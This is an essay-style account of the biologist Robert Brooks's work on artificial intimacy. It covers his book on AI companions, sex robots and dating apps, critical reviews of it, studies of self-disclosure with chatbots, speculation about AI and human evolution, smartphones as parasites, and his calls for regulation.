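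He may not have abandoned the earlier book altogether. The contents page from Columbia University Press, which published *Artificial Intimacy* in the United States, lists chapters called "How did sex become so complicated?", almost the phrase he had used in 2014, and "There's no such thing as free love". Some of the material on sexual conflict probably went into the new book and gave him a way to think about the technology.

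### *Artificial Intimacy*

Artificial intimacy is Brooks's name for technologies that engage the human capacities for friendship, closeness, love and sex. He divides them into virtual friends, digital lovers and algorithmic matchmakers. In *Sex bots, virtual friends, VR lovers*, an article he wrote when the book came out, Brooks (2021) counts therapy apps, game characters, girlfriend or boyfriend chatbots, and voice assistants such as Alexa as virtual friends. Digital lovers include sex robots, virtual-reality pornography and remotely operated sex toys. Matchmakers range from Tinder to Facebook's friend suggestions. He thinks sex robots mostly distract from the other technologies.

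The categories overlap. Brooks expects social media platforms to turn from matchmakers into virtual friends as their software learns to post and speak like a person. UNSW's *Virtual sex and dollbots could lead to exploitation, academic warns* already gives Facebook as an example of a virtual friend.

He connects these technologies to much older social behaviour. Monkeys and apes groom each other to build alliances, and people gossip for much the same reason. Facebook makes gossip easy and lets its users keep up with far more than the 150 or so friends they would otherwise have. Brooks warns that this takes time from friends and family. He writes that people spent about 192 minutes a day on gossip and other social "grooming" before smartphones, and that the average user now spends 153 minutes a day on social media. These averages don't show how much time people lost with their friends, because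 some of the 153 minutes is itself gossip, and some would otherwise have been spent watching television or waiting for a bus.

Closeness depends on self-disclosure, which means sharing personal things about oneself. Self-disclosure tends to build closeness when it is mutual and gradually becomes more personal. Brooks draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron randomly assigned pairs of people to ask each other either small-talk questions or 36 increasingly private ones. The pairs who disclosed more became much closer. He adds that people disclose a lot to computers, and like a computer better if it tells them about a weakness, such as running slowly because its scripts need debugging. He expected software to learn the most effective questions by searching online conversations.

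The step from the Arons' pairs to a chatbot is large. When two people exchange secrets, each takes a risk, which gives the other a reason to trust them. A computer programmed to confess to slow scripts risks nothing. If people warm to it anyway, they are responding to the form of disclosure without the risk that makes it informative between humans. Brooks was well placed to notice this because he had spent years studying costly signals in animals. This response also makes his warning about exploitation more plausible.

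Dating apps draw on how people choose mates. Brooks told UNSW that they are poor at finding compatible couples but good at pairing people of similar attractiveness and starting a conversation. He also said that the gap in attention between attractive and unattractive people on Tinder is probably bigger than in any mating market in history. That is hard to believe if attention is meant as a measure of mating, because a swipe takes almost no effort and some emperors kept hundreds of women from marrying anyone else. Brooks and Caithness had been more careful to separate attention from mating in their research on guppies.

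In a trade review for Books+Publishing, Chris Saliba wrote that Brooks expects the good to outweigh the bad, because lonely and sexually frustrated people will get some relief. Therapy software can guide people through cognitive behaviour therapy when they can't find or afford a therapist. Brooks's most contentious hope, in a chapter called "A Fembot army to disarm the InCel insurrection", is that better sex robots will make frustrated men less desperate and less violent.

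This has some evolutionary logic. Selection gave people desires for sex and affection, not a wish to maximize their number of descendants, so a machine might satisfy those desires without producing any children. But if some of these men mainly want the respect that comes with having a girlfriend, a robot could make things worse. Brooks had no experiment to decide between these possibilities.

Brooks warns that people tell private things to virtual friends they trust, and that the companies running them can use this personal data to keep people talking or to promote products and political candidates. UNSW also quotes him on the risks of blackmail and of machines that win someone's trust and then hand them over to a human scammer. He wants governments to regulate the technology and stop social media companies from monopolising the data. He opposes restricting it for being sexual, and worries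 that campaigners against sex robots and sex work will push governments to do so.

Brooks's account of self-disclosure has held up better than his examples, which describe the technology of 2021. When he was writing, Alexa was a typical virtual friend and few people had held a long, fluent conversation with a machine. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

### Two critical reviews

In the London School of Economics' *Book Review* in October 2021, Natalia Kucirkova praised Brooks's history of how technology has changed sex but found his treatment of intimacy too narrow. Kucirkova, who studies children's use of digital media, thought that comparisons with bonobos risked reducing intimacy to physical pleasure. She doubted that a sex doll would supply the empathy, understanding and sense of belonging that people also want. She wanted more on ethics and on social problems such as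 sexual inequality and toxic masculinity, and thought Brooks underestimated how long people would take to accept these machines in their private lives.

The charge about pleasure is not quite fair. In a passage she quotes from the book, Brooks writes that people build friendship and love by "paying mutual attention, being generous, and disclosing aspects of ourselves". This describes companionship, and it applies even to a chatbot with no body. Brooks also discusses sexual inequality at length.

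Her point about ethics is stronger. Brooks's likely answer is in his 2021 article, where he accepts that people deserve human company but points out that many can't get it. For them, he writes, an imperfect substitute "could prove far better than nothing". This is a reasonable defence of letting a lonely man have a chatbot. It doesn't cover the case where chatbots make families, employers or health services less willing to provide human company, leaving more people to choose between a chatbot and nothing.

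The reviewer for the *Border Mail*, a newspaper in regional Australia, was harsher, complaining that Brooks takes a male point of view and treats intimacy as a quasi-economic problem of how to acquire sex and secure a supply of it. The reviewer thought that this left out people's feelings, and that the technology was less new than Brooks claimed, since marriage brokers and letters had long served the same purposes as Tinder and Facebook.

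Brooks would probably accept the word "economic". He has used supply and demand to explain mating for much of his career, and can use it to predict where people will go without partners. But it doesn't show what those people are missing. A man who wants someone to care whether he comes home, for example, does not have an unmet demand for sex. Brooks has the better case on novelty, because a marriage broker knew one town and couldn't test thousands of approaches to see which kept clients coming back.

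The complaint about a male point of view is harder to dismiss. Schroeder (2012), reviewing the first book for *Evolution and Human Behavior*, had already extended its subtitle with the words "and sex may shape one's perspective of it". Brooks did write a good deal in that book about the burdens of motherhood, and in 2021 he imagined artificial intimacy serving people of all genders and sexualities. But his boldest claim for its social benefits is about calming frustrated men. He says much less about what women might want from a machine, or whether they would be safer if men had one.

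## Studies and arguments on AI companions and human evolution

### How people get close to a chatbot

Since his 2021 book, Brooks has begun to test its claim that a chatbot can take the other side in the mutual self-disclosure that brings people close. In slides for a talk on virtual friends, he draws a person's social world as nested circles, with about 500 acquaintances in the outermost, 150 friends in the next, and only a partner or best friend in the smallest. Escalating self-disclosure moves someone inwards. Following the Arons, he defines intimacy as integrating another person into one's sense of self.

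Psychologists measure closeness in a relationship with a scale called Inclusion of Other in the Self. A person looks at seven pairs of circles, ranging from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, and picks the pair that best fits the relationship. The scale is as easy to use for a chatbot as for a human partner, though the same overlap may not mean the same thing in both cases.

In their preprint *Human-Chatbot Relationship Development is Enhanced by Reciprocal Self-Disclosure*, Megan Eng, Sylvia Harmon-Jones and Brooks used the scale in an experiment that compared deep with minimal self-disclosure in chats with a chatbot. They found that the type of chat affected closeness through how much information people gave, how much they received and how personal the disclosure became. It had no significant direct effect.

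Brooks's mechanism predicts this pattern. If people had liked the deep chats only because they were less boring, some effect should have remained after the researchers accounted for disclosure. But the researchers could assign only the type of chat, not how much each person confided, so some people may have disclosed more because they already felt close to the chatbot. A small direct effect could also exist without being statistically significant.

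Other experiments support him in part. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a text version of the Arons' procedure in which 492 participants received replies from either people or a language model. When the AI was labelled as human, participants felt closer to it than to real people during deep conversations, apparently because it disclosed more about itself. Labelling it as an AI reduced the closeness without eliminating it. People who use companion apps generally know they are talking to software, so the results under the AI label are the better guide to how they respond.

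*You Go First* tested reciprocity more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 86 people to a chatbot that disclosed things about itself or to one that didn't, and a hidden person operated both. The preliminary results showed no significant difference. But with about 43 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect (roughly 0.6 standard deviations), so this is weak evidence against Brooks.

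PsyPost describes experiments that pose a bigger problem for his account. Psychologists varied a chatbot's questions and its tone separately. Deep questions led people to open up and to see the chatbot as more responsive, but tone mattered more. If so, a company could build attachment with warm replies alone, without having its chatbot invent secrets.

These short chats can't show what happens when someone talks to a companion every night for a year. The novelty may wear off, or the chatbot may take up time that used to go to friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. The researchers measured contact with one question about daily time spent with others in person, and the highest option was "more than 3 hours", so someone who went from seven hours to four would have given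 the same answer both times. The survey also can't rule out that people turned to chatbots because their social lives were already shrinking.

An experiment can separate cause from effect more clearly. Fortune (2026) reports one from CESifo, a research network based in Munich, which followed 12,365 French adults for four weeks. Participants thought their conversations with a chatbot went better than they would have with a human, but ended up lonelier. Most users presumably judge a companion by how each chat feels, so they may not notice that it is making them lonelier.

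### Jealousy over a partner's digital lover

AI companions may also affect people who never use them. *Digital Lovers and Jealousy* (Prochazka and Brooks, 2024) reports two experiments on how people expect to feel about such technologies. One varied how well "virtual friend" chatbots could engage a user socially and emotionally. The research also covered physically sophisticated sexual technology.

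Many evolutionary psychologists think that men's jealousy responds especially to sex, because a man may end up raising another man's child, and that women's responds especially to emotional attachment, because a man who falls in love elsewhere may take his time and money with him. These ideas are hard to test with human affairs, since people assume that sex and love go together. Machines are useful for testing them because a chatbot can't have sex and a sex robot can't make anyone pregnant. If a man is still jealous of his partner's sex robot, his jealousy must respond to the sex itself and not to a calculation about paternity.

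In an August 2025 post in the newsletter *Natural History of the Future*, Brooks presented such scenarios as a way to study the evolutionary basis of jealousy. They are less useful for predicting what will happen in real couples, because the participants imagined the technology and people are often poor at predicting their own emotions. A woman may expect to be furious about her boyfriend's chatbot and then find it tedious, or expect not to mind and then change her mind when she reads what he has been telling it. To find out what happens, researchers would need to follow couples from before one partner starts using a companion.

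### Could AI change human evolution?

Brooks considered a much longer timescale in "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", a 2024 paper in the *Quarterly Review of Biology*. He asked what might happen if people go on living with many different kinds of AI, leaving aside the possibility that AI will annihilate or enslave humanity. In a Worldcrunch article about the paper, he compares the spread of AI applications to the proliferation of microbes, plants and animals in a landscape.

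Ecologists classify relations between species by who gains and who loses. In mutualism both sides gain, as when a bee feeds on a flower and pollinates it. A parasite gains at its host's expense, and competitors each do worse because of the other. A chatbot doesn't have offspring, so the nearest equivalent of a gain for AI is that a successful product gets more users and its maker builds more like it. The comparison is still useful because it can describe one person's relations with different AIs, such as a helpful one with a translation app and a harmful one with a gambling app.

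According to Neuroscience News, the possible evolutionary changes include brain size, attention span and personality. The argument for smaller brains is that a large brain uses a lot of energy and a baby's large head makes birth dangerous. If people can leave much of their remembering and calculating to machines, those with slightly smaller brains might lose little and have marginally more surviving children. But food is plentiful in rich countries and caesareans have made large heads less dangerous, so these pressures are already weakening in the places with the most AI.

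The possible effect on sociability is less intuitive. Suppose that some people, partly because of their genes, become so attached to chatbots that they never look for a partner. They would have fewer children, so selection would make later generations less prone to such attachment, even while chatbots made many living people lonelier.

All of this depends on differences in reproduction. For a trait to evolve, people with more of it must have more or fewer surviving children than others, and the trait must be partly heritable. If AI makes a million people miserable but doesn't change how many children they have, there is no selection. The same is true if it lowers everyone's birth rate equally, since each genetic variant keeps its share of the next generation.

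Even then, change is slow. Suppose sociability has a heritability of 0.4, and less sociable people retreat to chatbots and have fewer children. If the average parent, counted once for each child, is then 0.05 standard deviations more sociable than the average for their whole generation, the next generation will be 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations more sociable. At 28 years per generation, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, still too small to notice in everyday life, would take 280 years.

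The technology would also have to keep favouring the same traits all that time. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, about a seventh of a human generation, the way people use chatbots has already changed a lot. The traits that help someone find a partner in a world of today's companions seem unlikely to still help in 2300. Culture can change much faster, because a teenager can pick up a habit from a friend in an afternoon and drop it by the end of term. Brooks therefore concludes that genetic effects will probably be small compared with the effects on well-being and culture. He also warns that predicting evolution is "a mug's game", and that warning applies to his predictions about brain size and attention.

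More recently, Brooks has asked whether AI itself might evolve. In the spring of 2026 he wrote about a *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI", which raised the possibility of a major evolutionary transition, a change on the scale of single cells joining to form bodies. Natural selection requires only copies that vary and differ in how well they spread, and software could meet those conditions without genes or a long wait between generations. In *Artificial Intimacy News #18*, Brooks had some doubts about the paper's arguments but thought that evolution and ecology had a lot to offer the debate.

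### Are smartphones parasites?

Brooks applied the ecological idea most fully to smartphones. He and Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University, published "Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?" in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. The paper appeared online in 2025 and in the journal's 2026 volume.

They were responding to the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind if it does the job of memory and he always has it with him and trusts it. As the Prindle Institute (2022) explains the thesis, a technology becomes part of a person by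 reliably playing a role in their thinking. By that standard, most people's phones would seem to be part of them.

Brown and Brooks object that the notebook serves only Otto, while a phone also serves other people. Downes, in a summary of the paper, quotes their point that what a phone does partly reflects "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it". Brown and Brooks propose treating the phone as a symbiotic partner, separate from its user but closely associated with them, which may help or harm them. A phone that guides someone home through a strange city is a mutualist. If it keeps them awake until 2 a.m. with videos they didn't mean to watch, it is acting as a parasite, because the company sells their attention to advertisers and they are tired the next day.

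In *Your smartphone is a parasite, according to evolution*, an article for the public, Brown and Brooks compare phones to head lice, fleas and tapeworms, and say that phones take people's time, attention and personal information. ANU's *Smartphones* makes the more careful claim that the relationship is parasitic "at least some of the time".

Brown told ANU that hosts need to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes take a bite of healthy tissue. The larger fish can feel the bite and chase the cleaner or go elsewhere. Phone users often can't detect exploitation, because a company can collect their data or adjust a feed without their noticing. Giving up the phone is also hard for someone who relies on it to remember things and find their way.

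A defender of the extended mind can fairly reply that outsiders also exploit the parts of a mind inside the skull. An advertising jingle stuck in someone's head since childhood serves a soft-drink company, but it is still in their memory. So a phone that serves someone else's interests could still be part of its owner's mind. The thesis may even justify stronger protection, because if a phone is part of its owner, a company that secretly manipulates it is interfering with a person and not just with their property. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) argues that whether devices are proper parts of who we are could make all the difference to how we design them and protect them in law.

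Both sides could therefore support many of the same laws. They differ more over the phone itself, since people try to get rid of a parasite but wouldn't want to lose part of their mind. Brown's later comments to ANU Reporter are compatible with both views. She said the lack of friction between people and their phones makes the phones useful but also makes that closeness open to exploitation.

One weakness of the biological comparison is that biologists usually measure a parasite's harm by its effect on the host's survival and reproduction, while Brown and Brooks count lost time, attention and data. An evening of pointless scrolling may be a real loss to someone without reducing the number of descendants they have. Brooks has since argued, in a 2026 article called "Smartphones are contraceptives", that phones reduce reproduction too. In *Artificial Intimacy News #19*, he summarises the claim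 as a fall in fertility that began with the launch of the iPhone in 2007. He also acknowledges there that birth rates in much of the world have been falling for decades, so the phone can explain at most the later part of the decline.

In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks don't think that self-control will solve the problem, because users are "individually outgunned" by companies that know far more than users do. They cite Australia's ban on social media for children as an example of the collective action they want, and also call for limits on addictive app features and on the collection and sale of personal data. The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI companions, which can collect what users confide in them as well as what they click on.

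### The newsletter and the case for regulation

Since March 2025 Brooks has developed these ideas in a free newsletter, *Natural History of the Future*. It includes a regular digest, Artificial Intimacy News, in which he comments on new research, court cases and films about people who love machines. In the first issue he looked into the origin of the term "artificial intimacy" and concluded that he had not coined it.

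Brooks published his most ambitious policy idea there in June 2025, asking whether it was time to charge companies for the human writing, art and experience they use to train AI, and to put the money into a global wealth fund. He compared this to how a few countries, most famously Norway, have saved their oil income for later generations. The case for sharing the proceeds is strong, since millions of people made the material and hardly any of them agreed to this use of it. But a government that can stop a company from drilling in its waters can't stop one from training its model in another country to avoid paying for data. The charge would therefore need wide international agreement, and it wouldn't by itself make companion apps less manipulative.

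Brooks now sounds more worried about AI companions than he did in 2021. Commenting on OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, he predicted that chatbots would be "social media on steroids" and do just as much damage. In the same issue, he welcomed research on how AI companions help Indonesian migrant workers in Hong Kong, who face difficult working and financial conditions. Brooks sees no contradiction between these views. They are compatible because a chatbot may comfort a domestic worker far from home even if the company that owns it is looking for ways to profit from her loneliness.

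China has gone further than Brooks proposes. Interim rules on human-like AI services, due to take effect on 15 July 2026, restrict products that let people interact emotionally with a chatbot. Brooks reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had already cut back their chatbots and that many users seemed unhappy. He summed up the official message as approval of AI for work and study but not for emotional interaction, and neither endorsed nor condemned it. His proposals with Brown concern addictive design and the trade in data, and would leave people free to fall in love with software. The Chinese approach might prevent more harm, but it would also take companions away from migrant workers.

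He is more cautious about whether people who rely on machines for closeness will lose the skills they need with each other, calling this "an open empirical question" that needs better research. By mid-2026 he was working on another book and hoped to finish it "before it is all redundant".

*Love, connection, and happily ever after* (Brooks, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, reviews two books on the science of human relationships, by Justin Garcia and Paul Eastwick. Brooks suggests that their hopes for satisfying relationships rest on a little science and some wishful thinking. The review has little to do with the other work discussed in this section.
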